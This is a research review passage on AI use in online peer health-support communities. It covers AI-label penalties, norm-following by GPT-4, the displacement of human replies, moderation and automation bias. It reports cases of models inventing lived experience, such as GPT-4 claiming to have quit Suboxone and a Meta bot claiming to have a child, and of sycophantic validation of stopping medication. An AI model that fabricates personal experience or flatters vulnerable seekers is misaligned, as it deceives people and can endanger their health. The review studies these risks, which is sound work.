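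To isolate the effect of knowing the source, researchers vary what people believe about who wrote a message. USC (2024) described an early experiment in which AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans did, but people felt less heard when they learned that AI had written the message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in that experiment felt equally heard by AI and humans when both were accurately labelled.

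Three other papers allow a rough comparison of the size of this penalty. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* had people rate medical advice credited to a human, an AI or both. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used advice for a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students spent 15 minutes exchanging personal answers with a partner they believed was live, but the partner's answers had been written in advance by other people or by Google's PaLM 2, a 2023 model.

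| Experiment | People | What they rated | Drop under an AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Influence of believed AI involvement* | 1,050 | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Quality of relationship advice | No significant drop |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Quality of relationship advice | 0.26 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Closeness to the partner | About 0.25 |

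A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation is small. A randomly chosen person who believed a human was responsible would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who believed an AI was responsible only about 57 percent of the time. In the experiments by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's text raised ratings more than the AI label lowered them, so people still rated AI advice quite highly when it was honestly labeled.

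GPT-4's advice lost its advantage over human advice when Festor and colleagues asked the question closest to lived experience, whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions or been in similar situations. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered scores on this question by 0.21 standard deviations. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), a series of nine studies with more than 6,000 people, also found that people rated identical messages as more supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

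The abstract of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports that people found messages credited to humans less empathic if they suspected AI had helped. If a community allows unlabeled AI replies, its members may therefore find even replies written by people less comforting.

Disclosing that AI only helped write a message may not reduce the penalty. In the medical advice experiment, the label crediting both a human and an AI lowered empathy ratings by 0.26 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as the label crediting only an AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report a clear "AI penalty" for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues offer one explanation, based on two studies with 399 people. Labels disclosing AI help didn't necessarily make people think badly of the sender, but they made the message weaker evidence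 of the sender's character. A kind reply normally shows that someone cared enough to write it, and a notice like Koko's makes that less certain.

The closeness experiment shows why a company might be tempted to let a model invent personal experience. PaLM 2 wrote as fictional students with invented memories, and used more language about feelings and relationships than the real students did. When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the fictional students than to the real ones after discussing emotional subjects. Labelling the partner as AI reduced closeness but didn't prevent it, so labelling a model as a bot wouldn't make an invented illness harmless. However, Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, and community members who are ill or lonely might respond more strongly or feel more betrayed.

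### Does the penalty shrink as people get used to AI?

Festor and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity may explain why they found so little bias against AI, but their results give this only weak support. They excluded nearly a third of the people in their first experiment for failing to recall correctly what they had been told about the author. When they repeated the label on every page in the second experiment, they found a penalty for AI about as large as in the earlier study of medical advice. The figures don't show a gradual decline in bias, though the tasks differed too much to rule one out.

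*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested familiarity more directly. People spent five minutes telling either a stranger or an AI about an emotional experience, and knew which it was. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, in another.

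The researchers also worked with OpenAI on a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25 to 32 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82 to 77 percent. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics, so chatbot use alone doesn't seem to explain the shift. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and didn't track whom people later turned to. People who become more willing to use AI may also still value the same message differently depending on who wrote it.

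### People who would rather tell a machine

Some people want a listener with no past or opinions. Someone with colitis who has had a bowel accident on a train may find it easier to tell a machine first. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 63 to 76 percent of people chose to share their experience with an AI rather than a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected it to be far less judgmental, while those who chose a human expected no difference.

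Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found the opposite preference, with people choosing a human's reply 57 to 62 percent of the time. Yet people felt more heard when they chose GPT-4o, though only slightly more when the human replies came from people selected for their skill. Compared with those skilled writers' replies, GPT-4o's did not reliably feel more authentic or make people feel more connected to the responder. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about being judged in a conversation than when they receive a single reply.

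In both papers, the humans were mostly strangers with no particular link to the problem. Neither paper compared a model with a fellow patient, which is the comparison that matters most here. People may also fear judgment more than they need to. After five minutes with a stranger, they rated humans as much less judgmental than they had expected. However, those who had wanted to talk to a human got less emotional support from the stranger than they had hoped for.

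People can react very differently to the same chatbot. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a stress chatbot wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another could tell it was a bot but wrote that "it still felt like it was trying to be understanding".

Shi and colleagues found that people generally rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI beforehand. An automatic analysis found the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not people had wanted them, so the difference in ratings probably came from how people received the replies. Asking for consent may therefore make AI support in a health community more helpful as well as more ethical.

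A community that uses a bot could ask seekers, before they post, whether they want replies from people only or from the bot as well. "People only" would be the safer default, since someone who posts in a peer group has usually chosen to ask people. The community should also tell seekers that human replies may take longer, so that they don't mistake a delay for indifference.

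## Do AI replies change how a community behaves?

Letting seekers choose who replies gives them some control over their own threads, but other members still read what a bot writes elsewhere in the community and may learn from it. Norms spread largely by example. Someone who joins the dementia forum reads a few threads, sees that people begin their advice with "in my experience", and starts a first reply the same way. Members thank the newcomer, who does it again. In communities with voting, a high score also encourages the habit. If a newcomer writes "you must", a moderator may edit the post or send a private message. After some months, the newcomer is one of the members that newer arrivals copy.

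A language model can affect how newcomers learn what belongs in a community. A bot that answers every post soon supplies much of what they read, and a model that removes posts changes which examples they see. A model that drafts members' replies changes how those members write, even though each reply appears under a person's name. These effects can matter even when no single reply is bad. For example, if most replies in a colitis group were polite, accurate and impersonal, newcomers might conclude that stories about their own illness didn't belong there.

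### Does a model follow a community's norms?

The most detailed test of this is *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, which Mittal, Kasson and colleagues published in March 2026. They chose five subreddits about recovery from opioid addiction and listed the norms for replying to someone seeking help. Six norms, such as respecting anonymity and not prescribing treatment, came from the communities' 42 written rules. To find unwritten norms, the researchers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to 50 posts. Members tended to upvote replies that described the writer's own recovery, offered hope and used the community's slang, and to downvote replies that shamed people for taking medication or dwelt on the writer's own frustrations. The researchers took more norms from 61 earlier papers on online health communities.

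They then gave GPT-4 more than 17,000 posts from people seeking help, all written from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In each prompt, they included the subreddit's name and description and asked for a reply that someone could post there. They used another model, Meta's Llama 3, to judge whether each reply followed each norm.

| Norm | Share of GPT-4's replies that followed it |
|---|---|
| Don't promote a clinic or product | 99% |
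| Respect anonymity | 94% |
| Don't overload a distressed person with information | 85% |
| Acknowledge the seeker's struggles or achievements | 75% |
| Don't prescribe doses or treatment | 65% |
| Match the support to what the seeker needs | 60% |
| Share lived experience | 30% |
| Cite credible sources | 5% |

GPT-4 broke the norm against prescriptive guidance in 35 percent of its replies, some of which recommended doses or schedules for cutting down. It also gave instructions based on guesses about the person. When someone in withdrawal wrote about constant anxiety, GPT-4 told them to do push-ups every morning, with no information about whether they could. Forty percent of its replies missed the seeker's need, and some of these ignored a plain request. For example, GPT-4 gave a list of medications to someone who had asked how to recover without medication.

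The 30 percent score for lived experience is more troubling than a low score would have been, because a model can follow that norm only by inventing the experience. One reply included the sentence "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself." "Subs" is the community's name for Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. Claims of relevant expertise also appeared in 35 percent of GPT-4's replies.

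Some of these figures may be too high. When people checked samples of Llama's labels, its F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the norm, and was only 0.71 for lived experience. Llama sometimes labeled ordinary sympathy, such as "I completely understand your frustration", as a claim to have been through the same thing. When GPT-4 merely repeated a dose that the seeker had mentioned, Llama sometimes labeled it as new advice.

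The version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023 and was already old when the paper appeared. Its prompt didn't include the communities' rules or an instruction to say that it was an AI. A current model given the rules and that instruction would probably do much better. Mittal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 followed some written rules especially well because its training data contained similar ones, but it often broke another written rule, the ban on prescriptive guidance.

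The study also didn't compare GPT-4's replies with human ones. Members of a recovery forum probably don't cite many sources either, so 5 percent may be no worse than their rate. No real seekers took part, so the results can't show how people would have reacted to the replies.

### When following a norm does harm

Three experts in substance use research then read 50 posts and replies for each norm to look for risks. Their main finding was that a reply can do harm by following a norm as well as by breaking one.

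| Norm | Why it helps between members | How GPT-4 followed it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share lived experience | It shows that someone got through the same thing | Claimed to have quit the same medicine | The seeker trusts the story of a recovery that never happened |
| Validate feelings | It reduces shame | Called a wish to stop medication "completely valid" without mentioning the risks | The seeker gives up a treatment that was keeping them safe |
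| Use the community's language | It shows that the writer belongs | Used words such as "addicts" and "clean" | Words that members use jokingly about themselves become insulting |
| Leave decisions to the seeker | It respects their independence | Hedged about treatment even when someone seemed to need urgent care | The seeker puts off getting help |
| Answer fully | It shows that the writer took the question seriously | Wrote at length to people describing dangerous drug use or suicidal thoughts | The urgent part gets lost |

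These norms work because readers can normally infer something about the writer from them. A person who says "I quit too" has usually quit, and one who uses the group's slang has usually spent time there. A model can produce the same words without the experience they imply, as Meta's bot did when it told a parents' group that it had a child. The validation problem is a form of sycophancy. In such cases, the experts wanted the responder to ask gently why the person wanted to stop.

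Communities therefore can't judge a bot by how many of their norms it follows. Raising the score for lived experience from 30 to 100 percent would make the bot worse. Bots need their own versions of the norms, so "share your experience" might become "link to a member's account of theirs". Moderators would also have to watch for replies that break no rule, which is harder than removing adverts. Mittal and colleagues suggest that communities tag some posts to discourage AI replies, especially posts that ask for lived experience or describe a high risk.

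The experts were identifying possible harms, and they didn't count how often each one occurred.

### Do AI replies crowd out human ones?

Even a bot that writes good replies could weaken a community if members stopped answering one another. The closest field evidence comes from a large Chinese mental health platform, where licensed counselors answer posts for free and also sell private consultations. In February 2023, the platform added a chatbot to one of its two public forums. The chatbot was soon writing nearly 100 times as many replies per week as the average counselor.

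Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026), in *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, compared counselors' activity after a chatbot arrived on their platform with the same weeks of the previous year and with a rival platform that had no chatbot. The counselors replied more often once the chatbot was there. Their replies stayed about the same length, but each received fewer likes.

One reason is that there were more posts to answer. By the paper's estimates, seekers' posts roughly doubled in the forum with the chatbot and fell by nearly two-thirds in the other forum, so much of the growth may have been posts that would otherwise have gone to the other forum. These estimates also rely on a comparison with 2022, when China still had strict COVID restrictions, so some of the change may be unrelated to the chatbot.

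The average combines opposite changes among different counselors. Those who had sold consultations but never posted in the public forum began to reply more, probably to attract clients. Those who had answered posts without earning anything from consultations replied less, even after Zhang and colleagues accounted for the number of posts. These unpaid counselors most resemble the volunteers in a peer community, who have no clients to win, so their drop in replies is the most worrying result for health groups. However, the size of the dataset implies that there were only 42 of them.

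*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), an experiment with general discussion threads, also found that AI replies displaced some human ones. In human-only threads, 63 percent of people who posted got no reply, compared with 27 percent in threads with a generic AI participant. But people in the AI threads replied to one another about a quarter less often (0.35 replies per person instead of 0.48). When the AI participants had personas, people replied to one another about as often as in human-only threads (0.50 replies per person). A health community couldn't safely copy this if the persona was an invented patient.

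In the same experiment, an AI reply encouraged people to keep taking part mainly when it arrived while they were still online, and no human replied that quickly. This suggests that a bot could help by responding at once to a post at 1 a.m., but might help less by adding a fourth reply to a thread that members had already answered.

AI can affect what people write after it joins a thread. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested several AI tools on an experimental platform and found that they led people to participate more and write more, but lowered the quality of the human conversation that followed.

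Banning AI content also has drawbacks. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studied bans on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13 percent, which suggests that people wanted to ask humans. The number of answers per question didn't change significantly, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within the expected time fell by about three percentage points. A similar delay could be much worse in a health community, where someone may be deciding whether to stop a medicine.

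There is little sign that chatbots have caused a large drop in posting in Reddit's support communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) covered 29 of these communities, including r/SuicideWatch, r/depression and r/stopdrinking. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, their posts fell by about 2 percent relative to hobby groups, too little to distinguish from no change. Before the launch, however, their posts had grown by an average of 11 percent a year relative to the hobby groups. This growth may have slowed, but it had varied so much before ChatGPT that the cause can't be determined from the study.

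Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether machines were writing the answers. They estimated that between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of machine-written comments rose by at most about 1.5 percentage points more in support communities than in hobby groups. Their detectors couldn't reliably recognize comments from some newer models, so the true rise could be larger.

These Reddit figures cover chatbots outside the community and AI text that members paste in, not a bot that replies to every seeker. Nobody appears to have followed a peer health community before and after such a bot arrived, so it is plausible but unproven that AI replies would displace members' own. A community could switch its bot on in some weeks and off in others and count the replies that members write to one another. This would show whether the bot quickly displaces members' replies, but it would probably miss a slow change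 in what newcomers think a reply should look like.

### Rules that suit the software

When a model decides what to remove, the community's written rules may change. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that volunteers learn about their community by applying its rules. They discuss borderline posts, notice that members have begun to use a word differently, and revise the rule. If a model takes over this work, the moderators lose some of that knowledge. They may also reword rules to stop the model from misreading them, until the guidelines contain only what the model can apply.

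For example, suppose a community uses a tool like Reddit's Rules Hub to enforce "no dosing advice", and the tool makes inconsistent decisions about members' accounts of coming off a drug. A tired moderator might change the rule to "no mention of doses". The decisions would become more consistent, but the honest accounts would disappear, and newcomers would learn from the remaining posts not to share their own, even though nobody had decided that the community no longer wanted them.

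Neumann and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, and it could also go the other way. A moderator who has to tell a model that warnings about lost tolerance are welcome is writing down a norm that was previously unwritten, and newcomers could learn it faster if the moderators published the same text. But Neumann and colleagues point out that some moderators may keep their instructions secret to make them harder to evade. The model would then apply different rules from the ones members can see.

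### Will members start to sound like the model?

Members may also pick up a model's style because other members reward it. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for machine-written comments in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. In support communities, the comments they identified expressed more warmth and praise than human ones, but less knowledge and less shared experience. Goel and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to answer dementia caregivers.

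Votes did little to discourage this style. In about three-quarters of the monthly comparisons, machine-written and human comments had similar scores. In all but one of the others, the machine-written comments scored higher. Many of these higher scores came from r/relationship_advice, and none came from r/SuicideWatch or r/mentalhealth, where La Cava and colleagues found very little machine-written text. They also counted subreddits about men's fashion and everyday tips as support communities, and examined only long comments. If members of health groups vote similarly, they could gradually teach one another to write replies that are kinder but less personal.

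None of these studies measured whether members' own writing became more alike over time. La Cava and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which found that AI suggestions make people's writing more uniform and more Western in style. Co-writing could have the same effect on a health forum, since many members would start from drafts by the same model.

If three members of the colitis group each accept the same suggestion from a model, the community would lose variety, and the person seeking support couldn't tell that all three replies came from one source. With a labeled bot, that person would at least have known to count the suggestion as one opinion.

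### Suspicion and false accusations

Members may also begin to doubt that the people they talk to are real. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in summer 2023, and eight of them worried that AI-written content would spread distrust. A moderator of a political subreddit said that the mere possibility of AI use led people to accuse one another of it. Other moderators thought AI text defeated the purpose of their community. One objected "This is ChatGPT's view" to an AI-written post on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.

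Five of the moderators believed that much of the AI text came from people who simply wanted to take part, and three mentioned members who used AI to improve their English. This makes enforcement uncomfortable, because the people moderators catch may be trying hard to fit in.

Enforcement also takes a lot of work. Six of the moderators pasted suspicious posts into outside detection tools, which they knew were unreliable. One moderator who had tried a detector on a creative writing subreddit said that "every poem got flagged as AI". When a network of bots attacked r/AskHistorians, the moderators couldn't delete posts fast enough. None of the 15 moderators named a health community as the largest they moderated, and both the models and the detectors have changed a lot since 2023.

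The problem persisted three years later. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), who researches online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, reports that members there increasingly accuse one another of being or using AI. The accused are often real experts, including a famous historian who had posted there for years, and rarely bots. Accusations fall more often on people with disabilities and people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries.

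The moderators delete public accusations that a member is a bot, but Gilbert admits that they have sometimes mistaken real people for bots and banned them. Gilbert also reports that some members withdrew after a false accusation, even though they could appeal. Besides judging whether an answer is expert, the team must now judge whether a human wrote it.

This is one moderator's account of a history forum, but a health community may be more exposed to the same problem because more of its members are ill or disabled. Someone whose illness makes it hard to concentrate may use a model to tidy a post, and someone who has explained the same symptoms to a dozen doctors may write a suspiciously polished account without any help. Calling either of them a bot also implies that their illness is made up, which could be especially hurtful to people whose doctors have doubted them.

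As with crisis alerts, false accusations are likely to outnumber correct ones wherever AI text is rare, as it seemed to be in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. If 10 of every 1,000 comments are machine-written, a detector that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of human comments will also flag about 50 human comments, so roughly six out of seven flags will be wrong.

### Communities' own rules on AI

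Rules about AI are becoming more common but are still unusual in support groups. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of Reddit communities in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6 to 1.2 percent, and among the largest 1 percent of communities it reached 17 percent. Support groups made up only 4 percent of the communities with an AI rule, compared with about 10 percent of those that had rules but none about AI. One reason may be that nearly half of the AI rules concern images, which matter more to art and celebrity groups. The count is two years old, so more health groups may have such rules by now.

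About 55 percent of the AI rules were outright bans, 24 percent were bans with exceptions, and 18 percent required members to disclose AI use. Moderators can enforce a ban only by guessing who wrote what, and a ban also applies to members who need help to write clearly. Disclosure rules are less strict. For example, r/suboxone, one of the communities that Mittal and colleagues studied, encourages members to say when they have used AI. But people tend to value a message less once they know AI helped to write it, so members have a reason not to disclose it.

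A health community might do better with a narrower rule that forbids anyone to claim an experience they haven't had, whether or not a model wrote the claim, but lets members use a model to tidy their own words. Moderators would still miss some invented stories, as they presumably did before chatbots existed, but they wouldn't have to ban people just for using a model.

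## Does keeping a person in charge remove the risks?

A community that lets members tidy their replies with a language model relies on them to read the result before posting. Developers of writing tools for peer support often rely on the same safeguard of keeping a person in charge while the model helps. How much this protects people seeking support depends on what the person in charge does.

| Arrangement | What the person can catch | What is likely to get through |
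|---|---|---|
| The model suggests wording and a peer writes the reply | Suggestions that don't fit the seeker or the peer's own experience | The peer's own mistakes, if the model doesn't question them |
| The model drafts a reply and a peer approves it | Obvious errors, a cold tone, a claim to an illness the peer never had | Missing questions or warnings, and false details that sound right |
| The model acts and a person reviews its decisions later | Wrongful removals, and mistakes that keep recurring | Harm done before the review, and crises the model never flagged |

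Suppose a peer had been asked to approve the model's confident reply to the colitis seeker, that her poor sleep would pass, before it was posted. A peer who had had the same trouble would probably have approved it because it matched their own experience. Nothing on the screen would have shown them that the model should have asked about bipolar disorder. If the model had posted the reply itself, a moderator checking its work at eight o'clock could easily have missed the same omission, and the seeker would already have read the reply.

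### The TalkLife trial

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) report the main controlled experiment on co-writing in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*. They tested HAILEY, a program that suggests changes while a peer writes. In 2021 they recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a large peer support platform, and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone had a short lesson in empathy, then answered ten real TalkLife posts on a separate site that resembled the platform's chat.

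In reply to a post about a job that was getting more stressful, a peer typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggested replacing the first sentence with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about talking to the boss. The peer could accept each change with a click, reword it or ignore it.

Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic in 47 percent of pairs and the reply written without it more empathic in 37 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. Average empathy, scored automatically from 0 to 6, was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, or about 20 percent higher with HAILEY. Among the 91 people who said they found writing replies hard, it was 39 percent higher (1.74 against 1.25), which brought their scores almost level with everyone else's.

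The 20 percent figure probably overstates HAILEY's benefit, because its developers trained it to raise empathy on the same scale that the scorer used. The larger gain for people who struggled with the writing is also less certain, because the researchers asked about difficulty only afterward, when having had help could have affected people's answers. The comparison by other TalkLife users is more reliable evidence, and it shows a modest improvement.

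Both groups in the HAILEY trial had traditional training, so the trial shows only that HAILEY added something to it. It doesn't support the claim by UW News, the University of Washington's news service, that HAILEY worked better than traditional training. The group without HAILEY scored 1.48, while the original TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11. The short training may therefore have helped more than HAILEY did, although the volunteers may also have been kinder than average.

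No seeker read these replies, so the trial couldn't measure whether seekers felt understood or whether their health improved. Sharma and colleagues also filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, and they measured empathy without checking whether the advice was sound. HAILEY's model was adapted from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so a current model would write much better suggestions.

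The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Tim Althoff, the senior author, told UW News that peers used the feedback as inspiration and did not follow it blindly. Of the 116 participants whose habits the paper classified, 65 often asked for help. Of those 65, 42 clicked to insert suggestions and 12 put the ideas into their own words. Only three of the 116 asked for help on every post and used it.

HAILEY could also suggest sentences such as "I know how difficult things can be at work." One participant complained that it "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A peer who clicks "insert" without removing such a sentence may be claiming an experience they haven't had.

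Later work with a stronger model found less copying. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore chatted with a simulated client while GPT-4o offered three suggestions after each message. Nine of them used the suggestions, adopting 29 percent on average, usually after editing or combining them. Professionals still found that the peer supporters missed distress and gave advice too early. One peer supporter proposed letting the software take over the conversation during short breaks, when nobody would be checking its replies.

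### Do votes reward good support?

A writing assistant also needs examples of good replies to learn from, and experts' ratings are expensive. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used Reddit votes instead. They took more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch and trained a small open model to imitate high-scoring comments. They then took pairs of comments from the same thread with scores at least 15 points apart, and adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring comment more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. Finally, they repeated this step with ratings from paid online workers.

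The workers rated the finished model's drafts about 4.4 out of 5 for empathy and 4.5 for safety, close to their ratings for GPT-5 nano. They rated members' real comments only about 3 for safety. A community could run such a model on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send members' posts to an outside company.

Votes show what readers liked, and most readers aren't the person in distress. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that votes may reflect popularity or what feels good to bystanders. The paid workers were bystanders too, so their ratings don't solve this problem. Earlier research on preference data found that people choosing between two pieces of advice slightly favor the more validating one. LLUMI's tests didn't measure whether its drafts agreed with seekers who were wrong, so the model may have learned agreeable support along with good support.

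The risk of training a model on votes also depends on the community. Strict moderators on r/SuicideWatch probably remove many dangerous comments before they collect votes. In the colitis thread, many readers voted for the advice to stop taking steroids before a moderator hid it, and a model trained on those votes could learn to give the same advice. Asking seekers a week later which reply had helped might provide a better signal, though they too may prefer the reply that told them what they wanted to hear.

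LLUMI can also revise a member's comment. To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-5 nano improve real comments, telling it to sound natural on Reddit and not to recommend crisis hotlines. This may make the revisions less formulaic, but a tool trained on them is less likely to remind a nervous peer to mention a helpline. The workers preferred LLUMI's revision to the original comment 82 percent of the time, even though the revisions often changed the member's meaning somewhat. They rated the revisions only 2.9 out of 5 for keeping the content and 2.7 for keeping the style.

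*PeerPen* put LLUMI's models into an imitation of Reddit and had 15 people use them to answer real posts. Participants could accept or ignore each suggested change, and they rated the revised replies above 4 out of 5 for keeping their original content and style. Several people who normally only read such communities said they would be more willing to reply with this help.

The order of work affected how participants felt about the reply. Those who wrote first and then asked for revisions tended to see it as theirs, while two participants felt they were mostly cleaning up the model's text. Writing first may also be safer, because a peer who has already thought about the post can compare the model's suggestions with their own ideas. One participant worried that easy drafting would remove the need to imagine how the other person feels. Another feared that someone would post a draft without reading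 it, and that a person in distress might receive the reply "I'm really glad to hear that."

### What peer specialists feared

The person left in charge of a model may be blamed for its mistakes. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* reports on workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users from one peer-run organization in New Jersey. They discussed comic strips about a model that recommends services and wellness activities. One specialist warned that if the model gave a ridiculous answer, mistrust could fall on "the person translating" it.

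Participants feared that a cautious company would make its model call the police automatically, and that the call could endanger the person it was meant to help. They worried about who would see details such as someone's immigration status or criminal record. They also expected specialists to lose confidence in their own judgment, and new specialists to learn to operate the software before learning to draw on their own recovery.

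They wanted service users to be able to refuse the model altogether, limit what it was used for and change their minds later. Specialists would put its suggestions into their own words, and people with lived experience would test it before and after launch. If the model made a mistake, the specialist would admit it, explain it and work out a correction with the person affected.

A person who rewords a model's suggestion can still pass on false information. One specialist asked a model for a housing authority's contact details and received two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist and a phone number that didn't work. Careful reading would not have revealed these errors, which the specialist found only by searching online and calling the number.

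The participants never used a working version of the system, so their fears are informed predictions. The organization had already decided to explore such a system before the workshops. Its specialists mostly work face to face, so volunteers on an anonymous forum might have different fears.

### Why people approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Direct tests on community moderators are lacking, so the best evidence comes from health care.

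A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues closely resembled having a peer approve drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error adequately, according to Epocrates.

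Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

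Volunteers may be even more likely to accept a model's mistakes. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Showing the model's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

However, a randomized trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, suggests that doctors who had a chatbot's help weren't copying it. Researchers could not distinguish their notes from those of doctors who worked without it. But these doctors also saw the patients themselves, while a forum volunteer knows only what the seeker wrote.

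Human review can work very well when there is something to check the text against. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. AI drafts seem prone to omissions. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, in which AI-drafted replies often skipped follow-up questions.

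### Two hundred drafts in one hour

Suppose a volunteer has an hour to approve 200 drafts, or 18 seconds for each. LLUMI's drafts average 331 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes about 80 seconds and reading all 200 takes nearly four and a half hours, not counting the time needed to read the seekers' posts.

Participants in the HAILEY trial flagged about 3 percent of its suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe. Many of these were merely irrelevant, and newer models may do better, but the same rate would mean about six bad drafts in the queue. The volunteer can deal with them in several ways:

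| What the volunteer does | Bad drafts that reach seekers | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 200 and misses errors as often as the doctors did | About 4 | Seekers assume someone read the replies properly |
| Reads 45 carefully, catches every error in them and approves the rest unread | About 5 | The same |
| Reads 45 carefully and leaves the rest unsent | None | 155 seekers are still waiting |

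Leaving drafts unsent is the only safe choice here, but it defeats the purpose of the tool. Shorter drafts would help, as would drafting only for posts that nobody has answered, since software often writes far more than people want. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in one New York health system used only 19 percent of the drafts they were given. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no response.

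Spreading the work among members would help more. If 100 members each wrote two replies with suggestions from a model, every reply would have an author who had chosen the thread and read it. But this would require 100 willing members, and communities often want model drafts because they are short of people.

### What a cautious trial would measure

A community that wants to try a model could first test it where it can't affect anyone, as *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal Message Management* recommends for hospital messages. After the community had told members about the trial, the model would sort posts and draft replies that only the trial team could see. If the results were good, volunteers who agreed to take part could then use its suggestions, but people would still make every removal decision.

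| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed crises | People read posts that the model didn't flag | A small sample may contain none by luck |
| Wrongful removals | Two moderators judge posts without seeing the model's verdict | Authors who never appeal are easy to overlook |
| Unsafe advice | Clinicians rate replies without knowing which ones had AI help | Raters may overlook a missing warning |
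| Human replies per post | Count replies that members wrote separately from drafts they approved | Approved drafts can make a quiet community look busy |
| Members who leave | Compare departures with earlier months and ask people why they left | Many leave because they are better |

Missed crises are the hardest to count. In the earlier example of a community with 10,000 posts a week, the detector missed five urgent posts. A moderator who read 1,000 of the unflagged posts at random would find an average of 0.5 missed crises. Even if the moderator found none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, or about 29 missed posts a week. A community with 300 posts a week can have people read all of them during the trial. A larger one could read a random sample plus the posts that scored just below the detector's threshold, where misses are more likely.

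The trial should also test the volunteers who check the drafts. As in the experiment with doctors, the team could plant drafts with known errors in the queue, tell volunteers beforehand that it will do so, and have the software block those drafts from reaching a seeker. The share that volunteers catch would show how much protection their approval gives.

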